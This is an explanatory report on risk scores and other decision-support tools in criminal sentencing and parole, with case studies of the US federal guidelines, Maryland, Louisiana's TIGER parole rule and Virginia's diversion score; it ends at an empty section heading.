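# Decision-support tools in sentencing: what they add for judges and social workers, and how far their recommendations should bind

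## How a sentence is decided and what these tools supply

Decision-support tools in sentencing are scoring forms and computer programs that inform or advise a judge, or the official who advises the judge, before the court sentences a person convicted of a crime. The best known estimate the chance of recidivism, or reoffending, which researchers measure in practice by a new arrest or conviction within a set period. Others show what courts did in similar cases, propose a sanction (any penalty a court imposes, from a fine or supervision to prison) or draft the papers a judge reads. Fazel and Wolf (2018), in *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, put the number of instruments for assessing the risk of violence alone at more than 200, across criminal justice and forensic psychiatry.

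A judge still passes the sentence in the courts that use these tools. How much the tools matter therefore depends on what they add to what the judge already knows, and on how free the judge is to disregard their output.

### The people who shape a sentence

After a conviction, the prosecutor usually argues for a particular sanction or a minimum severity, the defence lawyer argues for something milder, and the judge chooses within the limits of the statute. Neither lawyer is a neutral source on the offender's life, so many courts rely on a probation officer, who in many countries is a trained social worker, to write a pre-sentence report that describes the offender's circumstances and risk and advises the judge.

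In the US federal courts, a probation officer writes a presentence report in almost every case. The officer works for the court, not for either side, according to U.S. Courts' *Understanding the Presentence Process*. The officer interviews the defendant for about an hour about family, schooling, work, money, health and drug use, and checks the answers against records and with a relative or friend. The finished report covers the defendant's criminal record and finances, the harm to any victim and the programmes available outside prison. It also gives the range of sentences that the federal sentencing guidelines set for the case, which the judge must consider but need not follow. Both lawyers see a draft first and may object to any fact in it. The officer answers their objections in an addendum, and the judge then reads the report and addendum together.

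Scottish courts get a similar document from local authority social workers, and must obtain one before, for example, sending an adult to prison for the first time. Under the Scottish Government's *Justice social work reports and court-based justice social work services*, a registered social worker remains accountable for every court report that could affect a person's liberty, so a program's score reaches the court under a professional's name. Another edition of the guidance, *Justice social work*, lists what the writer should look into: housing, poverty, relationships, trauma, addiction, the person's own view of the offence and response to earlier supervision. The writer should also consider how each possible sentence would affect partners, children and anyone in the person's care. These effects are not part of any prediction of reoffending, though a judge may give them a good deal of weight.

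### What a sentence is meant to achieve

Legislatures give judges several purposes to pursue at once. Desert, or retribution, concerns the past and calls for a penalty in proportion to the offender's blame for the crime. The other main purposes concern the future. A sentence deters when the threat of it keeps the offender or other people from crime. It incapacitates when it physically prevents crimes, as imprisonment does outside the prison while it lasts. It rehabilitates when treatment, training or support makes the person less likely to offend again. Under the US federal statute (govinfo), a judge must consider all four. In 2026 the UK Parliament amended the list of purposes for England and Wales to make clear that protecting the public includes protecting victims of crime (Sentencing Council, 2026).

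These purposes can conflict. A man of 60 who killed his brother in a quarrel over an inheritance may be very unlikely to commit another crime, while a 20-year-old shoplifter with a drug habit may be very likely to. If incapacitation were the only aim, the shoplifter would get the longer sentence, which hardly anyone would accept.

Most American states with sentencing guidelines deal with the conflict through some version of limiting retributivism, a theory that the legal scholar Norval Morris set out in 1974. Garrett and Monahan's *Assessing Risk* (2019) describes Morris's version, in which desert sets only an upper limit on severity and a judge may consider the offender's risk below that limit. Frase's *Punishment Purposes* reports that the state guidelines also recognise a lower limit. Suppose a burglary deserves between six and 18 months in prison. A high risk of reoffending may then move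 the sentence towards 18 months but can never justify three years. A very low risk can bring the sentence below six months, perhaps to supervision at home, only if there is no lower limit, so the lower limit is the part of the theory that matters for tools meant to keep low-risk people out of prison.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model statutes, wrote a theory of this kind into its revised Model Penal Code in 2017. Reitz and Klingele, who led the drafting, explain in *Model Penal Code* (2019) that courts may pursue rehabilitation, deterrence and incapacitation only within the bounds of proportionality and only "when reasonably feasible". A judge's hunch that a defendant will be dangerous does not meet that test, which requires reasonable grounds for the prediction but not scientific proof. This requirement is probably the best argument for giving judges a risk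 score, since judges and parole boards make predictions anyway and a score at least has a track record that others can check.

Robinson (2003), in *The A.L.I.'s Proposed Distributive Principle of 'Limiting Retributivism'*, supported the proposal but doubted that it would work as its utilitarian supporters hoped. Judges may rely on forward-looking aims only as far as a sentence advances them, and sentences can do so only to a limited extent. He argued that the principle might therefore amount to little more than desert in practice. If he is right, a risk score can contribute little to a sentence even where the law encourages its use.

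A prediction gives the chance that a person will offend again. It doesn't measure blame or estimate how a particular sanction would change that chance, which a judge needs to know when choosing between sanctions. Two people may each have a 50% risk, but a year in prison might lower it for one and raise it for the other, who would lose a job and a home. The prediction also leaves out how far a sentence would deter other people.

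Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and past convictions. The judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for things the record does not contain, such as remorse, and ε for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's manner in court. A judge can therefore predict better than the tool by using U well, or worse by reacting to ε, and it is hard to tell from outside which has happened. A sentence also expresses views about desert and deterrence, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

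### Four kinds of tool

Databases of past sentences show what courts have usually done. The user enters an offence and a few facts about the case, and the program returns the range of sentences in similar cases. Lawyers can use the data too. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America*, defence lawyers there use a product named SentencingStats to argue for shorter sentences. The data can make sentences more consistent, but they cannot show that the usual sentence was a good one. If courts have sentenced some group too harshly, those sentences are part of the average.

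A risk score is a number, computed from facts about a person, that estimates their chance of recidivism. Staff often convert it into a risk category, such as low, medium or high. Other tools also give a recommendation, which is a specific sanction or action, such as supervision for people below a certain number of points or a prison term of a given length for a given offence and record. To turn a score into a sanction, someone has to decide beforehand how much punishment a given level of risk justifies, and a judge may not notice that this decision is built into the tool.

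Drafting software is the newest kind of tool. Wroblewski (2026) notes in *AI in Criminal Justice* that courts now encounter language models (programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it) offered as a way to summarise records and draft documents. A draft can influence a sentence through the facts it includes and the words it uses for them, even if it contains no number or recommendation.

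People disagree about whether risk scores count as artificial intelligence. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, includes them, partly because people regarded the early ones as AI when they were new. Most risk scores have little in common with a modern language model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the instruments in use around the world mostly rely on classical statistics. They could identify only one working system that uses advanced machine learning, a forecasting aid for Pennsylvania's parole board. The likely reason is that machine learning helps most with rich data such as images, sound or text, whereas a risk tool typically uses a short list of facts about age, criminal history and employment. Tests of newer methods on such lists have given mixed results. The newer models are also harder to explain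 in court.

### Building and testing a risk score

The usual way to build a score starts with past cases whose outcome is known. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weight for each fact that best fits those outcomes. Here is an invented example with three facts. The regression yields this equation, in which each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if not:

log of the odds of reoffending = −1.40 + 0.47 (under 25) + 0.88 (earlier conviction) + 0.43 (under supervision at the time of the offence)

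The odds are the chance of reoffending divided by the chance of not reoffending. For a man of 23 with an earlier conviction who was not under supervision, the sum is −1.40 + 0.47 + 0.88 = −0.05, which corresponds to a chance of about 49%. To spare staff the arithmetic, the builders divide each weight by 0.45 and round, so that being under 25 adds one point, an earlier conviction two and supervision one. The man has three points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the makers of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score for bail decisions, apparently also got its weights by rounding the results of a logistic regression to whole numbers. For the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), one of the most common tools in probation, researchers instead fixed the form of the score from theory and earlier studies.

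The builders next try the score on 100 new people and follow them for two years.

| Points | People | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 36 | 64 | 36% |

A cut-off is the score at which the category or the recommended sanction changes. With the cut-off at three points, 30 of 100 people fall into the high category. Sixteen of them reoffend, and the 14 who do not are false positives. Of the 70 people in the low category, 20 reoffend and are false negatives. Lowering the cut-off to two points reduces the false negatives to 12 but raises the false positives to 26. Statistics alone cannot determine which cut-off is better, because that depends on how bad it is to imprison someone needlessly compared with releasing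 someone who offends again. Policy goals can also determine the cut-off. Virginia's sentencing commission set its cut-off to divert a quarter of eligible offenders from prison.

Simple accuracy is a poor guide here. The cut-off at three points classifies 66 of the 100 people correctly, and the cut-off at two points classifies 62 correctly. A tool that called everybody low risk would be right about 64.

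For this reason researchers prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 36 reoffenders and 64 non-reoffenders in the table make 2,304 pairs. The reoffender has more points in 1,308 pairs, and the two are tied in 448. Ties count half, so the AUC is (1,308 + 224) / 2,304, or about 0.66.

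Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely predicted rates match actual rates. Of people given a 20% risk, about 20% should reoffend. The invented score is well calibrated because its percentages match the table. If the software instead printed 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% beside the same five scores, the ranking would not change and the AUC would stay at 0.66, but the tool would predict 54 reoffenders where there were 36. A judge would read "75%" on the 23-year-old's report when the real chance of reoffending was about even.

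*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of 11 common tools, with 597,665 people in all. It gave most weight to the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no involvement of the tool's developers. AUCs in those studies ran from 0.57 to 0.75, and in the six that tested the LSI-R, from 0.58 to 0.69. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found an AUC of 0.71 for OxRec, a newer tool that the review did not cover. So the tools rank people better than chance but make many mistakes, much like the invented score.

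The evidence on calibration is worse. Only two of the 36 studies reported it, both for Static-99, a tool for sexual offences, and in one the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. Fazel and colleagues also found that small studies, and studies by a tool's own developers, tended to report higher AUCs. They rated 14 of the 16 best studies as at high risk of bias. Many American studies, for instance, used records from a single state, so anyone who reoffended in another state was counted as not having reoffended. The reviewers found no eligible validation study of Virginia's score.

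A judge alone would not necessarily predict better. Fazel and colleagues cite earlier research in which such tools were typically more accurate than unstructured human judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that direct comparisons were mixed, with people matching the tool in some studies and falling well short of it in others. A modest AUC is a reason to doubt a tool's recommendation in a single case, but there is at least as much reason to doubt a confident hunch.

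### How far a recommendation binds

The same score can have different legal weight in different places. This report uses four levels of binding force, meaning how far a decision-maker must follow a recommendation.

| Level | What the decision-maker must do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Nothing, since there is no recommendation to follow | A pre-sentence report gives a score of three points and the reoffending rate of people with that score. |
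| Advice | Consider the recommendation | Software proposes supervision, and the judge may choose prison without explaining why. |
| Advice with a duty to give reasons for departing | Follow the recommendation or justify a different decision | Under the Model Penal Code, a judge may depart from the guidelines for "substantial reasons". |
| Binding rule | Follow the rule | A statute closes parole to every prisoner above a cut-off, whatever the parole board thinks of the case. |

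A duty to give reasons for a sentence has more effect when an appeal court can review the sentence, as under the Model Penal Code. Without that review, a judge might give only a stock phrase.

Garrett and Monahan report that American states have made risk instruments at sentencing advisory. Warren and colleagues describe these tools as generally advisory across the justice system but still class them as high-risk, because the scores often shape decisions anyway. Judges can also ignore advice that they are legally expected to consider, so a tool may have less influence than the law intends.

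An override is a decision by the responsible person to depart from the tool's score, category or recommendation. A probation officer may override a category before the report reaches the judge, and the judge may override any recommendation in it. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the tool's output. It is easy to compute but can be misread as a measure of the tool's influence, since a judge who would have ordered supervision anyway also agrees with a tool that recommends it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a randomised trial of a bail score in which judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the score.

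Critics of these tools often worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of such over-reliance in the court studies they reviewed, though there are few good ones and nearly all are American. There is firmer support for anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number on a later judgment, because experiments have found it in professional judges as well as jurors. Anchoring does not require any trust in the machine. A judge who would have given 12 months might see a recommendation of 36, think it absurd and settle on 20. The court would record this as an override, but the defendant would serve eight months more than if the judge had never seen the number.

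## From binding rule to advice: US sentencing guidelines and Louisiana's parole score

From 1987, US federal judges had to follow the federal sentencing guidelines in almost every case. Since January 2005, they have had to calculate and consider the recommended range but may sentence outside it. Comparing the years before and after that change provides some of the best evidence on what legal force adds to a recommendation. Louisiana moved in the opposite direction in 2024, when its legislature made release on parole depend on a risk score that the parole board had previously treated as one consideration among several.

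### One cell of the federal grid

Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984, largely because judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The act created the US Sentencing Commission, an agency in the judicial branch, to write the guidelines. They centre on a grid with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record. Each cell gives a range in months, and the top of the range is usually about 25% higher than the bottom.

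Suppose a man hands a bank teller a note, leaves with $5,000 and later pleads guilty. Robbery starts at level 20. Robbing a bank adds two levels, and a guilty plea normally takes off three, which leaves 19. He previously served two years for burglary, which counts for three criminal history points, and got probation for theft, which counts for one. Four points put him in the third column, where the range for level 19 is 37 to 46 months.

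If the judge also concludes that he showed the teller a gun, that adds five levels and raises the range to 63 to 78 months. Under the mandatory guidelines, the judge could reach this conclusion on the balance of probabilities, even if the man had never admitted it and no jury had considered it. The judge then had to sentence within the higher range, unless the case had some unusual feature that the Commission had not taken into account.

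Freddie Booker's case showed how much such findings could lengthen a sentence. A jury convicted him of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it. That verdict and his long record produced a range of 210 to 262 months. At the sentencing hearing, the judge found that Booker had also dealt in a further 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge sentenced Booker to 30 years, about eight years more than the jury's verdict alone would have allowed.

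In United States v. Booker (2005), five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the federal guidelines violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial when judges raised a defendant's mandatory range by finding facts themselves. Any fact that raises the maximum sentence, apart from an earlier conviction, must be admitted by the defendant or found by a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The top of the range counted as a legal maximum because judges had to obey the guidelines. As a remedy, a different majority of five struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory, instead of sending the extra facts to juries. Justice Stevens noted that everyone agreed the guidelines would have raised no constitutional problem if they had been advisory from the start. A judge may therefore still find the same facts on the same standard of proof and calculate the same range from them, as long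 as the judge is free to sentence outside it.

Although the federal guidelines are advisory, the Court held in Gall v. United States (2007) that judges must begin by calculating the guideline range correctly and must explain any sentence outside it. The Court also told appeal courts to defer to the judge on the resulting sentence. Kentucky's judges must likewise give reasons when they set aside a bail score.

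Until 2025 the Commission's manual described three steps. A judge calculated the range, considered "departures", which were grounds listed in the manual for leaving the range, and then considered whether the general purposes of sentencing in the statute justified a "variance". Judges had come to rely mostly on variances, since these needed no support in the manual. In April 2025 the Commission voted to remove the departure step, effective 1 November, but kept the reduction for defendants who help prosecutors pursue someone else. Judges may still weigh the facts described in the deleted passages, so the amendment simplified the procedure without changing how far the range binds.

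### Judges after Booker

Shortly before the guidelines stopped being binding, about 72% of federal sentences fell within the recommended range, by the Commission's count. The share was about 62% in 2006 and a little over 40% in the early 2020s. These figures exaggerate how often judges reject the guidelines on their own initiative, because prosecutors ask for many of the sentences below the range, to reward a defendant who has testified or to settle large numbers of immigration cases quickly.

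Differences between judges are a better guide to the effect of making the guidelines advisory. For *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010), the law professor Ryan Scott studied the federal court in Boston, which, unusually, made its sentencing documents public, so he could link each sentence to a judge. The court assigns cases at random, so over time the judges should see much the same mix of defendants. Scott found that the judge's influence on sentence length had doubled since the change. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by more than two years.

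Ten judges in one city are weak evidence about the whole country, but Crystal Yang, an economist and law professor, also found that differences between judges had roughly doubled when she linked hundreds of thousands of federal defendants to their judges in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014). Judges appointed after Booker followed the guidelines less closely than those who had started when the guidelines were binding. In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang found that the gap in sentence length between Black defendants and comparable white defendants had widened by almost two months, or about 4% of the average sentence, partly because prosecutors charged Black defendants with offences that carried longer mandatory minimums.

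So the binding rule had kept judges' sentences more alike, and some of that consistency was lost when the guidelines became advisory. Whether the loss matters depends on how good the guideline sentences were, since consistent sentences can all be too long.

The guidelines still had considerable influence after they became advisory. In Peugh v. United States (2013), the Supreme Court relied on Commission data showing that when a range moved up or down, actual sentences moved with it. The Court held that using a harsher range adopted after the crime violates the constitutional ban on retroactively increasing punishment, even though the range does not bind the judge.

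### Wrong sums in Maryland

Sentences may follow recommendations because both reflect the seriousness of the crime. Researchers can isolate a recommendation's effect only when recommendations differ for reasons unrelated to the crime.

Maryland's sentencing guidelines are voluntary. Before sentencing, someone fills in a worksheet, adds up points for the offence and the offender, and reads the recommended range off a grid. For *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012), Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl redid these calculations and found mistakes in about 10% of the recommendations, which gave judges a range that was too high or too low for the facts. An arithmetic mistake is unrelated to how serious the crime was, so if defendants with inflated ranges got longer sentences than similar defendants with correct ones, the recommendation was the likely cause.

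In drug cases, the direct effect of the recommendation was about half as large as the ordinary correlation between recommendations and sentences. For example, if sentences were six months longer on average where the recommendation was a year longer, about three of those months would come from the recommendation itself, and judges would have added the other three anyway.

In violent cases, judges followed the worksheet about as closely as in drug cases when it gave too high a range, but more closely when it gave too low a range. An error that lowered the range therefore shortened a violent offender's sentence by more than an equal error in the other direction lengthened it. For property crimes, the researchers found no effect of the guidelines.

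The study's design depends on the errors being accidental. If whoever filled in the worksheet tended to round up for defendants who seemed worse for reasons not recorded in the file, those reasons would explain part of the apparent effect. Because the results differed by crime, the one-half figure also may not hold for another court or another tool. Still, these were real sentences, and judges who were free to disregard the recommendation gave people longer or shorter ones because of arithmetic errors.

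### Dice and other anchors

A judge can rationally follow a guideline, because its range reflects what a commission thought suitable or what other judges do. A stricter test of whether numbers sway judges irrationally is whether a number with no information in it affects their sentences as much.

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran that test with German legal professionals in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). In one experiment, participants, most of them junior lawyers, read the file of a woman who had shoplifted repeatedly. Each then threw a pair of dice, loaded to total either three or nine, to produce the prosecutor's sentencing demand in months. Those who threw a three gave her a little over five months on average, and those who threw a nine gave nearly eight. In other experiments, a journalist's question or a demand that participants knew to be random had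 a similar effect, and experience did not reduce it. A further experiment suggested that this happens because incriminating facts come to mind more readily after a high number.

These were small studies in which nobody went to prison. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), a meta-analysis by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues, pooled them with other work, for a total of 29 studies and about 8,500 participants. It confirmed that anchoring affects legal judgments, though the strength of the effect varied widely. Many participants were students or members of the public, not judges, and most were deciding a written scenario. In court, lawyers argue against the number, which might weaken the anchor, but the Maryland errors suggest that some of the effect remains.

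### Louisiana makes a score a condition of parole

Parole is supervised, conditional release from prison before the end of a sentence. Although it comes after sentencing, it determines how much of the sentence a person spends in prison, and judges have often chosen prison terms assuming that parole would be available. Louisiana now uses a risk score as a binding rule in parole decisions.

The score is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University (LSU), and the lawyer Keith Nordyke developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant, using 15 years of records on what happened to more than 100,000 people released from the state's prisons. Nordyke told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that the aim was to find the prisoners most likely to return to prison and give them counselling, therapy and job training.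 From 2018 the parole board also saw the scores.

The score's inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier revocation of parole. Nearly all of them were fixed before the person entered prison, and none reflects what the person has done there since. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, pointed out to ProPublica that work history depends partly on the jobs available where a person grew up. Drug convictions depend partly on where police patrol, and Black people are convicted of drug crimes more often than white people although they use drugs at about the same rate.

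LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) puts TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, against 62% for the 13-question form the state used before. The same article reports that 42% of people return to prison within five years. A form that rated everybody low risk would therefore be right about 58% of the time, so 80% is a real gain if it holds up. At 80%, though, about 200 people in every 1,000 get the wrong rating, and the figure does not show how many of them would have stayed out of trouble. That number mattered less when a wrong rating meant a counselling course someone didn't need.

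Before 2024, a low-risk rating was one of several conditions that let a Louisiana prisoner get parole by a majority vote. Prisoners who didn't meet them all could still get parole if the panel was unanimous. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), signed by Governor Jeff Landry, made the conditions compulsory and required a unanimous vote for everyone. The current statute, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, allows parole "only if" the prisoner has a low-risk rating from a validated instrument approved by the head of the corrections department. It names neither TIGER nor a cut-off, so the department can change how many people qualify by approving another instrument or moving the boundary of the low category, without a vote in the legislature.

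The statute gives nobody the power to override the rating. To be eligible for parole, a prisoner must also have no major disciplinary offence for three years and must complete 100 hours of pre-release courses where the prison offers them, drug treatment if needed, and some education or job training. A prisoner who completes all of these programmes may still be ineligible because of the rating.

Calvin Alexander was in that position. He was 70, nearly blind, in a wheelchair and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, and he had a parole hearing in September 2024. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to him that TIGER had rated him a moderate risk and that he was no longer eligible for parole. Past parole violations count heavily in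 the score, and Alexander had broken the terms of his parole after a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out past his curfew.

Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record, but the board heard his case in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica published its investigation in 2025, he had been out for nearly four years, working as a truck driver, and had not violated his parole. One success does not show that the board was generally right to release people despite moderate scores, and Alexander might have done worse, but the board can no longer hear the evidence that would distinguish the two men.

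ProPublica reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of a prisoner's score. Seven national experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large groups of prisoners from parole.

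The rule bars board members from releasing anyone with a moderate rating, but they may still refuse someone with a low one, and they often do. In August 2025 four of five members voted to free Ray Soileau, who was serving 14 years for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother and the local assistant police chief both asked for his release. The fifth member thought him a danger to his family, and one vote against was enough to keep him in prison. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) describes the hearing and notes that his case would have needed a unanimous vote under the old law too, because he had assaulted an officer.

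### The fall in parole and the state's defence

The board paroled 185 people in Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before, as Verite News calculated from the board's data. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share in which the board granted parole fell from about 48% to 26%. At the old rate, the board would have released about 343 people from the 714 hearings. By this reckoning, fewer hearings account for roughly three quarters of the fall in paroles and a stricter board for the rest.

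The second part is surprising if the score identifies lower-risk people. For most of the period, only people with low ratings could get a hearing, so the board should have been seeing a safer group than before and releasing a larger share of them. The unanimity rule and the five new members Landry appointed to the seven-person board probably outweighed the effect of this filter. The score accounts for only some of the drop in hearings, since the longer period required without disciplinary offences also excludes people.

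Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, defended it by arguing that hopeless applications were crowding out deserving ones. But ProPublica found that the board's caseload had already dropped by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) presents the reforms as the will of the state's citizens and adds that the law is not the only reason for the decline. People convicted of violent offences made up about 43% of prisoners in 2012 and more than 55% in 2025, so the remaining cases are harder. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, told Verite News that reforms in 2017 had made many more people eligible and that the board had since worked through most of them.

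These trends are real but gradual, while parole releases fell abruptly. The state released an average of 32 people a month on parole in 2023 and six a month after the law took effect in August 2024.

Sheryl Ranatza, the board's chairman at the time, relied on a different figure in the annual report. About 23% of the people the board had released returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of all released prisoners. Ranatza took this as proof that careful, individual review works. The comparison does not show that parole itself prevents crime, because the board chose people who looked safe. It is fair evidence that the board could identify safer people, though, and for part of that period the board was free to release someone despite a moderate score. The figure is therefore a poor defence of a rule that removes that discretion.

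Many of the people the score excludes will still leave prison early, because Louisiana law also shortens some sentences for good behaviour, and the board does not control those releases. In 2025 the board began reviewing this group's risk and needs to set suitable conditions of supervision, which is close to the use TIGER's developers intended.

The law may also be open to constitutional challenge. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so tying it to a score the prisoner cannot lower appears to increase the punishment after the fact. In Garner v. Jones (2000), the Supreme Court considered whether such changes create a significant risk of longer imprisonment. Someone like Alexander, who already had a hearing date, could make a stronger case than a prisoner whose prospects were always remote.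 Louisiana could reply that parole was never guaranteed, and the Court has allowed some retroactive changes to parole procedure. But Peugh applied the constitutional ban on retroactive increases in punishment to a sentencing range that judges were free to depart from, which makes it harder to argue that the ban does not cover a binding cut-off.

Later legislation has not changed the low-risk rule. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) opened a separate route to parole, with no score condition, for some foreign prisoners awaiting deportation, if the governor and the district attorney both approve the hearing. Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a survey by a Louisiana charity that helps people after release, describes a new programme for women near the end of their sentences and more time for prisoners with conditional parole to finish their courses, but no change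 to the use of scores. But the number of people the rule can apply to will shrink, because under the Louisiana Legislature's *§574.22. Parole ineligibility* (2024), people who committed their offence on or after 1 August 2024 have no access to parole, with a few exceptions, whatever their score.

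## Virginia and Pennsylvania: risk scores given to sentencing judges

Judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania may disregard the result of a risk score, whereas Louisiana's parole board cannot release a prisoner whose score is too high. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to a study by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. Virginia offers the best evidence on how such a score changes sentences, because it introduced one across the state on a known date and has kept records of felony sentences since 1995.

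### Points for age, sex and marriage

Virginia abolished parole in a 1994 law that also required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened the terms of violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, an agency of the judicial branch, had to build a risk score for choosing whom to divert.

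Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe how the commission developed the risk score. Its staff drew a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders who had served no time or had recently left jail or prison, and built the score from facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years of their return to the community. Six judicial circuits tried an early version before the Nonviolent Risk Assessment came into use statewide on 1 July 2002.

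Virginia's risk assessment covers people convicted of drug crimes, larceny or fraud for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes anyone with a current or past violent conviction, anyone who sold a large quantity of cocaine, and anyone whose offence carries a mandatory term. The 2002 version based the score on the type of offence, any additional offences, the person's sex, age, employment and marital status, recent arrests or confinement, and previous felony convictions and adult terms in custody.

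On the 2002 worksheet, a 27-year-old man who had no regular job and had never married scored 36 points before his offence or criminal record was counted: eight for being male, 13 for being under 30, nine for lacking regular work and six for being single at 26 or over. The limit for a diversion recommendation was 35, so he could not get one. In July 2004 the commission raised the limit to 38, which left him two points for his offence and record. At 31, he would have scored only eight points for age and 31 in total. Five or more earlier terms in custody added nine points, four fewer than being under 30.

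Points like these make sense as a prediction but are hard to defend as a measure of blame, since nobody deserves a longer sentence for being single. In 2013 the commission revised the instrument and dropped employment and marriage. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that incarceration, reoffending or racial disparities changed as a result. Staff still complete the assessment for drug and property offences, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*.

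### What the judge sees and may ignore

A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets after conviction, though both sides can know the result while they negotiate a plea. The cover page shows the recommended range of sentences and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the preparer ticks if the score is low enough. A judge who wants the score itself has to turn to a later page, which gives no estimate of the chance of reoffending.

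If the guidelines call for a sentence of more than 12 months, the tick recommends diversion to probation or a shorter jail term. If they call for 12 months or less, it recommends diversion to probation or another sanction outside jail.

Judges can decline the diversion recommendation without giving a reason. The guideline range is also advisory, but under the rules in the Virginia commission's *2025 Annual Report*, judges must give a written reason for a sentence outside the guidelines. When the box is ticked, an alternative punishment and an ordinary term within the range both count as following the guidelines, so the tick adds to the sentences a judge can impose without explanation.

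The duty to give reasons is fairly weak, because a defendant cannot appeal on the ground that the judge ignored the guidelines. In the year to June 2025, the commission could not identify a reason in 337 of 1,677 sentences below the range, or in 284 of 1,924 above it. One of the most common reasons it could identify was that the judge had accepted a plea agreement. About 81% of sentences agreed with the guidelines. Judges have some incentive to comply, because the legislature votes on their reappointment every eight years and has formally considered their compliance rates since 2009. But a judge can have a perfect compliance rate while sending every low-risk defendant to jail, as long as the terms are within the range.

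Judges can also be lenient more easily now without a low score. Since July 2021, a judge who finds that a defendant accepted responsibility, showed remorse or gave substantial assistance may treat the bottom of the range as zero, if that figure was three years or less. The judge can then order no further time in custody and still count as following the guidelines, so a tick in the box now adds less than in 2002.

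### People just either side of the cut-off

In the first years of the statewide score, judges diverted 44% of the people recommended for diversion and 16% of those assessed but not recommended. The recommendation did not cause all of that gap, because people with low scores also tend to have shorter criminal records.

Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it, a method known as regression discontinuity. Someone with 38 points and someone with 39 are usually much alike, but only one has the box ticked. If sentences rise gradually with the score and then jump at the cut-off, the tick probably caused the jump. This would not work if the people filling in worksheets adjusted scores to get particular defendants under the limit. Stevenson and Doleac checked for this and found no sudden change at the cut-off in defendants'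 race, sex, age, offence or recent convictions.

People just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In the 2023 appendix, the difference is 1.75 months, where the average sentence was 10.7 months. The margin of error is wide, from about five days to more than three months. This effect is separate from anchoring, since the recommended range printed on the page is the same whether or not the box is ticked.

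Like the 2019 paper, the final version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), finds that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but that this achieved little of what the state wanted.

### No fewer people in prison and no less crime

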